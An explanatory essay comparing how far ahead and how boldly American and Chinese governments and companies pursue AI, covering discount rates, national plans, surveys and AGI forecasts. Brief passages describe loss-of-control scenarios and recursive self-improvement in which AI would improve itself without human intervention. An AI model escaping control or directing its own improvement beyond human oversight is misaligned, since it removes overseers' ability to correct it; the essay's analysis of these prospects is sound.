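# Time horizons and risk appetite in American and Chinese AI development

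## What do "time horizon" and "risk appetite" mean for a state or a company?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and they appear to want different things from it. American companies are spending heavily on systems that they hope will match or outdo people at most mental work. Chinese companies and officials talk more about putting AI into factories, cars, hospitals and shops. Many commentators attribute this to a difference of temperament, with America gambling on a distant prize and China patiently spreading practical AI. That view combines claims about time horizon and risk appetite, which can describe a government, an agency, a company or an investor. An actor's time horizon is how far ahead it looks when it weighs the benefits and drawbacks of a decision. Its risk appetite is how much chance of a given kind of loss it will accept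 for a given gain.

Both American and Chinese commentators make this claim. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft's announced AI spending for 2026 at $650 billion, and warns that the rest of the American economy could become part of "a giant, risky bet on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people). The Chinese entrepreneur Sima Huapeng says that America is building God while China is looking for uses, a line that Xi Chunying (席春迎, 2026) took as the title of *美国在造上帝，中国在找落地*.

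The idea that China is patient is much older than AI. People often illustrate it with Chinese premier Zhou Enlai's remark, during President Nixon's visit in 1972, that it was too early to judge the French Revolution. Nixon's interpreter, Chas Freeman, later explained that Zhou meant the French unrest of May 1968 (Campbell, 2011, *'Too early to say'*). Freeman thought the mistake had survived because it suited a stereotype about far-sighted Chinese statesmen, though he allowed that the stereotype was partly perceptive.

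Applied to AI, the claim conflates several things that can vary independently, such as being practical and being patient. The Chinese companies in Xi Chunying's essay want to know whether an AI product can cover its costs within six months or a year, while American investors accept years of losses in return for what amounts to an option on the future. By that account, the Americans are more patient. But CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes American backers who expect the gains to be imminent, which makes the same spending look hurried. The claim also treats each country as a single actor, doesn't specify which risk is at issue, and assumes that both countries are doing what they would most like to do.

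### Some AI terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical AI system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Other writers require more. Michael Froman, in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, describes a self-improving intelligence that surpasses human cognitive power and can carry out real office work. His description includes recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Someone who expects this loop to start soon has a reason to value a lead of a few months highly, while someone who doesn't may see AGI as one more product or as a marketing word.

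Translation also causes problems. Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, notes that in 2017 one could safely translate Beijing's term 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose AI". China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 lists the term separately from general-purpose large models, so that translation no longer works.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run models. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has published its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). Open-weight models can make it harder to score countries separately. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model in its customer service,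 and CSIS points out that American diffusion is therefore partly due to Chinese models.

In this subject, "Western" mainly means American. When Froman writes of Western chatbots, his example is ChatGPT. Europe is worth including only where it differs substantially from both the United States and China.

### Putting a number on patience

Economists usually express patience as a discount rate, the yearly rate at which an actor marks down future gains. A high rate means impatience. The present value of a future gain is

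PV = V / (1 + r)^t

where V is the gain, r the discount rate and t the number of years until it arrives. A gain of 100 in ten years is worth about 46 today at a rate of 8%, and about 16 at 20%. Over twenty years the figures are about 21 and less than 3. So the patient actor values the ten-year gain nearly three times as highly as the impatient one, and the twenty-year gain about eight times as highly. A difference in discount rates hardly matters for a chatbot that will earn money next spring. It matters a great deal for a chip industry that will take two decades to build.

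Some horizons end more abruptly than the formula suggests. An official who expects to change posts in four years, or a fund that must repay its investors in its tenth year, may give almost no weight to anything after that.

A high discount rate doesn't necessarily reflect impatience, either. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) distinguishes time discounting, which covers every reason for caring less about a future consequence, including doubt about whether it will arrive, from time preference, which is wanting satisfaction now rather than later, other things equal. Suppose a company discounts at 8% a year but also faces a 10% chance each year of losing the project altogether, through bankruptcy or a change in the law, for example. Each year of waiting then multiplies the value of the gain by 0.9/1.08, which equals 1/1.2. The company will behave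 like one that discounts at 20% and faces no such danger, and an outsider who saw only its investments could not tell the two apart.

John Rae, the Scottish economist who opened this field in 1834, argued that some nations grow richer than others partly because the psychological desire to accumulate varies from country to country. He also saw that circumstances could have much the same effect. People who spent freely in the West Indies, where life was short, became thrifty when they moved to healthier parts of Europe. Frederick and colleagues found that later attempts to measure discount rates disagreed enormously, even within single studies, partly because one number cannot represent all the considerations involved. Paul Samuelson, who proposed the standard model in 1937, called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave as it describes. This evidence concerns individuals, and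 a government made up of many offices is unlikely to be more consistent, so "China's discount rate" is at best a loose figure of speech.

### Putting a number on boldness

The corresponding measure for risk is the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that an actor would accept in exchange for a gamble. A gamble with a 10% chance of winning 1,000 and a 90% chance of winning nothing has an expected value of 100, so a risk-neutral actor would swap it for a sure 100. Suppose instead that an actor's satisfaction, or utility, equals the square root of its winnings, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.16. A sure 10 gives the same utility, since √10 is also about 3.16. The actor would therefore trade the gamble for 10, and the 90 it gives up in expected value measures its caution.

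That calculation assumes the actor has no other wealth. If it also has 10,000 in the bank and applies the square-root rule to its total wealth, its certainty equivalent rises to about 98, even though its attitude to risk hasn't changed. A rich company can look bolder than a poor one simply because the same bet is small relative to its wealth, which is a good reason to be careful about inferring national character from the budgets of Alphabet or Microsoft.

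Any description of risk appetite also has to specify the kind of loss, because at least four kinds are at stake in AI, and a state or company may accept one while refusing another.

- Financial loss. CSIS finds exposure on both sides: American share prices lean on expected productivity gains, and China may sink scarce money into industries that mature too slowly.
- Loss of political or social control. A government may fear what AI lets citizens say or organise, or what it does to jobs. It may also hope that AI will strengthen its hold. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing wants frontier breakthroughs for sovereign control of the technology, and diffusion for political legitimacy.
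- Accidents and catastrophe. These run from a faulty medical tool or a deliberate misuse up to a loss-of-control scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.
- Falling behind a rival. The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 frames AI as a contest whose winner takes overwhelming economic and military advantages, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*. At the extreme lies a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that AI offers any such finish line, and recalls that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years.

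Reducing one of these risks can increase another. A developer that delays a model for more testing lowers the chance of an accident but raises the chance that a competitor gets ahead, so "risk-averse" is a vague description unless it specifies which loss the developer fears more. For example, Biden administration officials restricted chip exports to China because they feared losing a lead, knowing that this would cost American firms sales and damage relations with Beijing. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* quotes Graham Webster's interviews with people who served in the administration, some of whom recalled a belief that AGI might be close.

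An actor's willingness to take a risk also depends on who bears the loss. An even chance of gaining or losing 100 is worth nothing to a risk-neutral actor that bears both outcomes, but it is worth 50 if someone else bears the loss. Financial losses fall largely on investors, at least at first, whereas a serious accident could harm people who had no say in taking the risk.

### Whose horizon, and whose appetite?

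Qian, in *Inside China’s Giant AGI Wiki*, advises anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously to first specify what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. Her example is "Way to AGI", a wiki with over two million visitors where hobbyists mostly learn how to make money from chatbots. Of the 129 foreign sources it recommends, she counts three that focus explicitly on AGI. A popular craze of this kind and the Politburo's views reveal little about each other.

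Seven kinds of decision-maker recur in both countries, and each has its own time horizon. Central governments can set targets far ahead. The German broadcaster DW reports that China's "AI Plus" plan aims at a fully AI-powered society by 2035. Local officials usually want growth that will show while they are still in office. According to American Affairs, China's provinces and cities have a role in AI policy that has no equivalent in the United States. Regulators tend to be blamed for accidents and get little credit for products that work. Armed forces must weigh the risk that a weapon malfunctions against the risk of losing a war. Large technology companies can fund long projects with profits from older businesses, whereas start-ups have to show results before their cash runs out. Investors in either need some way to get their money back.

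One country can easily be patient at one of these levels and hurried at another. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic on whether China is racing to AGI, therefore considers policymakers, laboratories and investors separately.

### Preference, belief and constraint

Nobody can directly observe a state's or company's discount rate or utility function. Outsiders see only its behaviour, which depends on its preferences (how patient or bold it is), its beliefs (what it expects to happen, when, and with what odds) and its constraints (what it can afford, obtain or lawfully do). They can infer its preferences from its behaviour only after allowing for its beliefs and constraints.

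An impatient company can invest more than a patient one if it expects success sooner. A company that discounts at 20% and expects AGI to bring it 100 in two years values that prospect at about 69 today. A company that discounts at 8% and expects the same 100 in ten years values it at 46, so the impatient company will invest more. Similarly, a cautious actor can value a gamble more than a risk-neutral one if it believes the odds are better. If the square-root actor from before believes that its chance of winning 1,000 is 50% instead of 10%, its certainty equivalent rises from 10 to 250, well above the 100 at which a risk-neutral actor who puts the chance at 10% would sell. Heavy American spending on AGI could therefore come from people who are neither patient nor fond of risk but expect a large success soon, though they will look reckless to anyone with a longer forecast.

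Constraints, by contrast, can make a firm look more cautious than it is. A firm that cannot get enough advanced chips will build small, efficient models, whatever it would have done with more. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese laboratories still want more high-end chips, even though they have reorganised their work around the shortage. This is hard to reconcile with a pure preference for modest AI. Observers disagree about how much constraints explain. Asia Times sees two industrial logics shaped by different constraints rather than a contest of values. Brookings credits both necessity and government policy, and Froman leaves the question open with the phrase "by choice or by necessity".

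The three causes also influence one another, so they are harder to separate than the arithmetic suggests. Qian argues that a laboratory short of compute has an incentive to favour theories of AGI in which compute is not decisive, such as those based on robots that learn from the physical world. She thinks constraint, policy and sincere conviction have probably developed together in China. She says much the same of the United States, where chips are plentiful and the favoured theory requires many of them.

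Public statements help only partly, because companies choose their words for customers, investors and officials. Qian gives the example of MiniMax, a Chinese start-up that its peers regard as purely commercial. In February 2026 it claimed that AI was writing 80% of its new code. An American laboratory might well have presented this as a step towards recursive self-improvement, but MiniMax never used the term. A later article in The Wire China describes how two Chinese frontier models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, surprised people who had mistaken Beijing's talk of deployment for a lack of interest in AGI.

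An actor's choices after a constraint loosens are better evidence of what it wants. According to Brookings, after Washington relaxed its controls on one advanced Nvidia chip, the H200, Beijing limited imports to favour China's own chip industry. The shortage that Chinese AI companies still faced was the central government's choice. That choice appears patient, since it gave up computing power now for a stronger domestic supplier later.

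## How far ahead do the two governments plan?

China's published AI plans extend much further ahead than America's. China has targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035, while the main American document, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, mostly lists things that federal agencies can do soon. Distant targets are easy to announce, so they are evidence of patience only if officials later check progress, fund the work and keep to the targets when that becomes expensive.

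### China's targets

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists goals for three dates, each with a target for the "core" AI industry and a larger one for related industries. In August 2025 the State Council (2025) added a second set of goals in its "AI Plus" opinions, which instruct ministries and provinces to bring AI into six fields, from scientific research and manufacturing to public administration. Some of these goals concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user.

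| Year | 2017 plan | AI Plus opinions (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Core industry above 150 billion yuan; technology in step with advanced countries | |
| 2025 | Core industry above 400 billion yuan; some technologies world-leading | |
| 2027 | | Penetration of smart devices and AI agents above 70% |
| 2030 | Core industry above 1 trillion yuan; China the world's primary AI innovation centre | Penetration above 90% |
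| 2035 | | China fully in a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" |

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. It mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, by the count of Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). But none of the plan's 20 headline indicators is specific to AI. The closest is the share of GDP from the core industries of the digital economy, which planners want to raise from 10.5% to 12.5%. *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, EUCLERA's English translation, marks that indicator "anticipatory", so officials are not bound to reach it. Eight of the 20 are binding, including those for grain capacity, forest cover and air quality.

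The 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AGI in half a sentence, promising to encourage several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, though the Jamestown Foundation traces the idea back to a mention of "general artificial intelligence" in the 2017 plan. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* observes that "exploring" implies neither a near-term timeline nor confidence in any single route.

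The AI Plus opinions, only seven months older, don't mention AGI. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, Gong Ke of Nankai University took this as a sign that Beijing puts more weight on diffusion. (He said the opinions leave out chips too, but they call for breakthroughs in AI chips.) The government's work report for 2026, which covers a single year, doesn't mention AGI either. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, infers that Beijing sees AGI as a longer-term goal, worth exploring for some years but not urgent.

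### Did China meet its earlier targets?

By the official count, China's core AI industry in 2025 was three times its target size for that year and already exceeded the target for 2030. Industry minister Li Lecheng valued it at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) gives the same figure as an estimate by a research institute under Li's own ministry.

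*China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (Ma, 2026) reports that a second institute under the same ministry estimated 4.77 trillion yuan for 2025. That institute presumably defines the industry more broadly. China therefore beat its 2025 target by a factor of three or twelve, depending on which institute's estimate is used, and neither estimate shows how much of the growth the plan caused. The target for related industries hasn't changed. In March 2026 the head of China's main planning agency predicted that they would pass 10 trillion yuan by 2030, the same figure as in 2017 (Xinhua, *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030*, 2026).

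Beating a target can also mean that the target was low. Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar writing in DigiChina's forum, says Chinese clean-energy plans tend to "under promise, over deliver". China added 55 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2021 and 315 in 2025, and he says it far exceeded the five-year plan then in force.

The goals without numbers are harder to check. China seems to have met its goal of bringing "some technologies and applications" to a world-leading level by 2025. The legal scholar Angela Zhang notes in the same forum that robotaxis have expanded to more than 20 Chinese cities, while American authorities have allowed commercial services in only six. But the State Council did not say how to judge whether China had become the world's primary AI innovation centre.

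The AI Plus percentages have a similar problem, because the government has not said how it will measure penetration, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything*. The State Council's examples of smart devices include AI-equipped phones, computers and cars. The target of 70% by 2027 is not very ambitious if owning a new phone counts, but it is extremely ambitious if a factory has to rely on agents in its daily work. Estimates of current use differ just as widely. At a Chatham House discussion in 2026, the China specialist James Kynge said that 67% of Chinese industrial enterprises were already deploying agents. Yet in December, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), an industry ministry official said that just over 30% of major manufacturers used any AI, roughly the share the minister had reported for the end of 2025.

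Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, reads the percentages as signals of where party officials and companies should direct their efforts, with the details left to sectoral and provincial plans. She would rather judge the policy by output per worker in each industry. Her reading fits the earlier record, since the industry ministry followed the 2017 plan with a three-year plan that contained some concrete metrics (DigiChina's *Translation* (2018)). Chinese goals tend to be vaguer when their target dates are further away.

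Spending is a better guide to commitment than percentage targets. The AI Plus opinions call for more public funding and more "patient capital", meaning money from investors willing to wait many years for a return, but they name no sum. Firmer support comes through other channels, including state investment funds. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing was planning up to 500 billion yuan in extra subsidies for chip companies. Charles Sun writes in DigiChina's forum that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and that subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs at some data centres that install Chinese AI chips. This spending is mainly meant to make China independent of American suppliers, a goal Beijing has pursued for much longer than AGI.

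### What survives a change of president?

The United States has no five-year plan, and presidents have made much of its AI policy by executive order, which a successor can cancel by signing another. Joe Biden's main AI order, of October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered his staff to write an AI plan.

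The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the AI Action Plan and describes them as near-term goals that the government could conceivably carry out. *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025), from the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, notes that they are nonbinding. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* finds more near-term action in the plan than long-term vision, but doesn't treat this as a fault. In Hyperdimensional's *America’s AI Action Plan*, Dean Ball, who did much of the drafting in the White House, explains that the drafters asked what the government could do immediately, with tools it already had, to bring about "flourishing in the long term".

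A plan of that kind can be checked within a year. GovCIO's *One Year Later* reports that several recommendations have become working programmes. But a short-term plan can go out of date quickly, even under the president who issued it. *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) found that by July 2026 the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities had departed from the plan and was unsettling markets.

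American policy has been steadier where Congress wrote it into law and funded it. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 set aside about $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, including $39 billion in incentives for factories. Trump urged Congress to scrap the law in March 2025, but Congress left it in place and that July raised a related tax credit for chip plants from 25% to 35%. The Trump administration then renegotiated the terms, most visibly in August 2025, when it took a stake of roughly 10% in Intel in return for grants that the government had mostly promised the company already. The act also authorised large increases in research budgets, but Congress never fully funded them.

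The nearest American equivalent to a Chinese long-range target is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data and use them to build AI for research. The department says it aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order's own deadlines are much shorter, such as a first working demonstration within 270 days. The work also depends on available appropriations, which are set yearly, and the next president could revoke the order.

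Some policies outlive the documents that created them. In January 2025 Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres. Trump revoked that order on 23 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out (Software Improvement Group, 2026), but his replacement order kept the idea of using federal land. Biden had likewise left in force Trump's February 2019 order starting a national AI initiative. Government testing of advanced models has continued under a new name, with less emphasis on safety. Export controls on chips have lasted through both presidencies, with several reversals in the details. Both presidents wanted America to stay ahead, and they disagreed mostly about how much to regulate companies.

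### Does China play a long game?

Two American authors have made the best-known case that China plans decades ahead. Michael Pillsbury, a former Pentagon official, argued in *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015) that Chinese hawks had persuaded their leaders to follow a secret strategy for replacing the United States as the leading power by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. Rush Doshi's *The Long Game* (2021) makes a more careful claim, based on a large collection of Communist Party documents. Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, finds that Beijing first tried to blunt American power, after the Tiananmen crackdown, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse. In his account, it began building its own regional order after the 2008 financial crisis and took its ambitions global after Brexit and Trump's election in 2016.

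Michael Pillsbury's *The Hundred-Year Marathon* and Rush Doshi's *The Long Game* support each other less than their titles suggest. Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, has argued that Pillsbury's evidence doesn't support his claim of a secret plan. Doshi's account doesn't depend on a secret timetable. He argues that Chinese leaders kept a broad aim and changed their methods whenever their view of American power changed, so each phase began with a shock they hadn't planned.

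The United States Studies Centre argues that China can set long-term policies and steer investment towards them because it has no election cycles or changes of government. It cites an earlier industrial plan that greatly expanded Chinese manufacturing, despite mixed results in aviation and integrated circuits.

The end of zero-Covid is the standard counterexample. Xi Jinping defended the policy at the Party congress in October 2022. Protests broke out in several cities in late November, and by early December the government had abandoned most of its controls, even though it was winter and many old people had not had a booster dose. Because he faced no elections, Xi could keep an expensive policy going for almost three years and then drop it with little to stop him. Technology companies have faced similar but milder reversals, and Zhang warns that sharp swings in regulation can frighten Chinese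 investors and entrepreneurs.

Several scholars think the system normally works by improvisation. Sebastian Heilmann and Elizabeth Perry, in *Mao's Invisible Hand* (2011), trace a "guerrilla" style of policymaking back to the Party's revolutionary years, when leaders set the direction and let subordinates experiment. Yuen Yuen Ang's *How China Escaped the Poverty Trap* (2016) calls the more recent version "directed improvisation". AI policy looks much like this. The State Council's 2017 priorities included swarm intelligence and "cross-medium intelligence", but it could hardly have foreseen the chatbot boom that began five years later. Trivium China notes that agents entered the new five-year plan within months of becoming popular, and considers this speed typical of Beijing. Responding quickly is useful, but it doesn't show that the government can plan far ahead. Paul Triolo, another DigiChina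 contributor, says that five-year plans became high-level guidance long ago.

Improvisation can also be wasteful. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium describes in the same forum how local governments rushed to build data centres to meet targets, often with little regard for demand or local grid capacity. The new plan is meant to bring that construction back under central control.

David Lubin, an economist at Chatham House, points out that private consumption was 40% of China's GDP in both 2005 and 2025, although Chinese leaders have talked for twenty years about shifting the economy towards household spending. Beijing has clearly not done what it announced. Lubin's explanation is that Xi subordinates economic policy to geopolitics, which keeps exports, manufacturing and innovation in first place. On that reading, China has held to one course for two decades, though not the one it announced. An economist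 would also expect a very patient actor to hold consumption down to pay for investment, although Chinese households never chose the policy.

The evidence partly supports the idea that Beijing plays a long game. It has long pursued manufacturing strength and technological self-reliance, and has made real sacrifices for them, as its limits on imported Nvidia chips show. It is much less steady about methods, and its published plans set no timetable for AGI. The American government has also been steady about its aim, and its methods change more predictably because election dates are known in advance.

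### Are Chinese people more patient than Americans?

Survey results don't fit the national stereotypes that people use to explain these differences. The largest survey is the Global Preference Survey, which Armin Falk and colleagues described in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018). Interviewers questioned about 80,000 people in 76 countries in 2012. To measure patience, they asked each person to choose between a payment today and a larger one in twelve months, varying the amounts to find roughly where the person switched. To measure risk-taking, they did the same with a sure payment and a lottery. They also asked people to rate their own willingness to wait and to take risks.

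Respondents in both countries were more patient than the world average, Americans by about 0.8 standard deviations and Chinese by about 0.4. Americans were also slightly more willing than average to take risks, while Chinese respondents were close to average.

An older study found Chinese respondents more willing than Americans to take financial risks. Elke Weber and Christopher Hsee (1998) asked students in China, the United States, Germany and Poland how much they would pay for various risky investments and how risky each one seemed. The Chinese students offered the highest prices, and the Americans were among the most cautious. But the Chinese students also judged the investments to be less risky. Once Weber and Hsee adjusted for this, the national groups looked much alike, with most people in each country offering less for investments they saw as riskier. In the terms of the previous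 section, the students differed more in belief than in preference.

Weber and Hsee suggested an explanation, the cushion hypothesis. In a society with close family networks, relatives will help someone who loses money, so a financial gamble is less dangerous there. In a follow-up study, they found the same national difference for investments but not for medical or academic decisions, where relatives can do less to make up for a loss. We therefore can't assume that a finding about stock prices also applies to AI accidents or to a government's fear of unrest.

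Even a perfect survey of individuals would be weak evidence about states. In Falk and colleagues' data, country of residence explained only about 14% of the variation in patience and 9% of the variation in risk-taking. Two randomly chosen Americans can easily differ more from each other than the average American differs from the average Chinese person. Few people decide AI policy, and neither country selects them at random. Someone who has spent forty years rising through the Communist Party, or who has founded a technology company and then gone into government, may be very different from the national average.

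Politicians' jobs also affect how far ahead they plan. Survey respondents make choices about their own money and future, but even a patient senator has good reason to act impatiently when an election is two years away.

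## When do people on each side expect AGI, and what do they think it will be?

Outsiders can't judge a company's patience from its spending on AGI unless they know when it expects AGI to arrive. Suppose a project costs 100 today and will return 300 once AGI exists. If AGI is two years away, the project is worth doing at any discount rate up to 73% a year, so even a very impatient company would pay for it. If AGI is twenty years away, the company's discount rate has to be below about 5.6%. Timing matters even more for chips, because those installed in 2026 will be obsolete long before 2046. A company that buys chips mainly to build AGI must therefore expect it fairly soon, although most buyers also hope to earn money from ordinary AI products in the meantime.

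### American forecasts

The leaders of American AI laboratories give some of the earliest dates. Qian reports that in January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could, within six to twelve months, do most or all of what software engineers do. Sam Altman of OpenAI aims to have AI in 2028 that can build its own successor without human help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found much later dates elsewhere.

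| Who | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Some frontier laboratory leaders, early 2026 | AGI | 2027 to 2030 |
| Prediction markets and models based on compute trends | AGI | 2030s |
| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Forecasts differ partly because definitions do. The researchers gave answers 69 years apart for two milestones that sound similar, and rewording a question about a single milestone can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. But Sarma and colleagues also found that people with the same definition, employer and data often disagree about timing.

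The researchers' forecasts are also old. Their median date for the first milestone was 13 years earlier than the 2060 median from a survey just one year before. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so a new survey would probably give an even earlier date.

Confident short-term forecasts have a mixed record. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a small website that grades well-known predictions, had settled five by September and marked four as misses. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Five hand-picked predictions are a poor sample, though, and by May 2026 AI was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, so Amodei's forecast looks late but not baseless within his own company.

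American officials disagree with one another too. Some Biden officials believed AGI was near, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also describes. In the Trump White House, the AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea "a distraction", and his colleague David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which doesn't require AGI. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it will be "all over" if America loses AI to China, according to the China specialist Matt Sheehan in Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*.

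Some prominent researchers reject the early dates. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that large language models alone cannot lead to human-level intelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations change slowly even when technology improves quickly. An investor who agreed with them would need far more patience than one who agreed with Amodei.

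### How AI might build better AI

The earliest dates depend on recursive self-improvement, which Qian calls the dominant working theory at American frontier labs. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, sets out the theory in detail. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

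The process starts with coding. AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and passed 80% in May 2026, according to Dong Jing's (董静) summary of the paper, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. AI then takes over the research, proposing hypotheses, designing and running experiments, and working out why they failed. Anthropic reported that its systems completed 1% of internal research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August.

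Once AI can do all of a researcher's job, a company can run many copies of it. A leading laboratory employs a few thousand researchers, but the paper estimates that the computers one such company already owns could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers. An improvement to the underlying model would reach every copy at once.

Whether the gains compound depends on the returns to research effort, which the paper calls r. Roughly, r is the number of times AI's capability doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. In a simple model, AI does all the research, and the amount done each month is proportional to AI's capability. Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 1, doublings come at a steady rate. If r is 0.8, each takes about 19% longer than the last, so progress slows instead of exploding.

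Historical studies of three areas of AI research put r between about 1.2 and 1.9. In the simple model, each doubling would then take 11% to 28% less time than the last. The paper calculates that if such returns continued after full automation, AI progress could become ten times faster than today's within about a year and a half.

The calculation is uncertain because its historical estimates describe human researchers and r could fall as the easier ideas run out. Copying an AI researcher doesn't create more chips, so millions of them would have to share the same hardware for thinking and for experiments. GovAI calls the evidence preliminary but finds that the feedback could overcome these obstacles. Anthropic's figures also come from a company that gains if investors believe in rapid progress. Hinton and Bengio have less to gain, and *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*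 (Olson, 2026) reported the paper as a warning.

AI research suits this kind of loop because nearly all of it happens on computers. Code runs immediately and software can score the result, whereas a chemist or manufacturer has to wait for a physical process.

### A slower loop through the physical world

Many Chinese researchers want AI to learn by interacting with the physical world. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), describes building a brain that understands language, images and physical surroundings, then giving it hands and feet. The brain would predict what will happen when it acts, observe the result, and use the difference to improve itself. Qian finds versions of this idea among company founders, academics and scientists at state-backed institutes.

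The brain has to be multimodal, handling images, sound and other inputs as well as text. It also needs a world model, which predicts how its actions will change its surroundings. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-affiliated laboratory, describes this as a move from predicting the next word to predicting the next state of the world. A robot then acts and collects the results. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that an AI which learns only from stored data cannot go beyond what people have already expressed, and that physical experience removes this limit.

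This loop is slower than the American one. A company can run thousands of copies of a program overnight, but a robot learning to fold shirts has to fold real ones in real time, and someone has to repair it. Chinese local governments have paid for training camps where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, but that is few compared with the number of copies of a program a company can run. The plan draws on China's manufacturing strength, and Qian adds that its longer timeline allows time for the country's chip supply to improve.

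Many Chinese researchers don't fit this account. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese laboratory pursuing AGI, shows no clear interest in robots. Z.ai treats coding agents as central, despite its chief executive's remarks about hands and feet. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, considers robots crucial but expects large models to remain the foundation.

The exceptions have also multiplied since Qian wrote, around the time of the March 2026 Five-Year Plan. That same month, Luo Fuli, who leads AI development at the phone and car maker Xiaomi, told officials and investors in Beijing that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year (Chow, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, 2026). In September, 35 researchers from Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", which maps five levels of self-improvement (The Rundown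 AI, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*, 2026). At the fifth, AI would govern its own improvement without human intervention. By November, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*, 2026). The embodied theory now looks like one of several Chinese schools of thought. It also has American adherents, since Google DeepMind and the start-up World Labs are both building world models.

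The two sides also differ, perhaps more lastingly, in how dramatic they expect AGI to be. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhang Peng cites a common view that AI counts as AGI once it matches the average person across a wide range of abilities. On a definition like that, he says, reaching AGI is a matter of time rather than principle. By contrast, the survey behind the 2047 estimate asked about machines that beat people at everything. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) suggests that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in artificial superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. This is one writer's impression, and Wu, for one, speaks of surpassing human intelligence.

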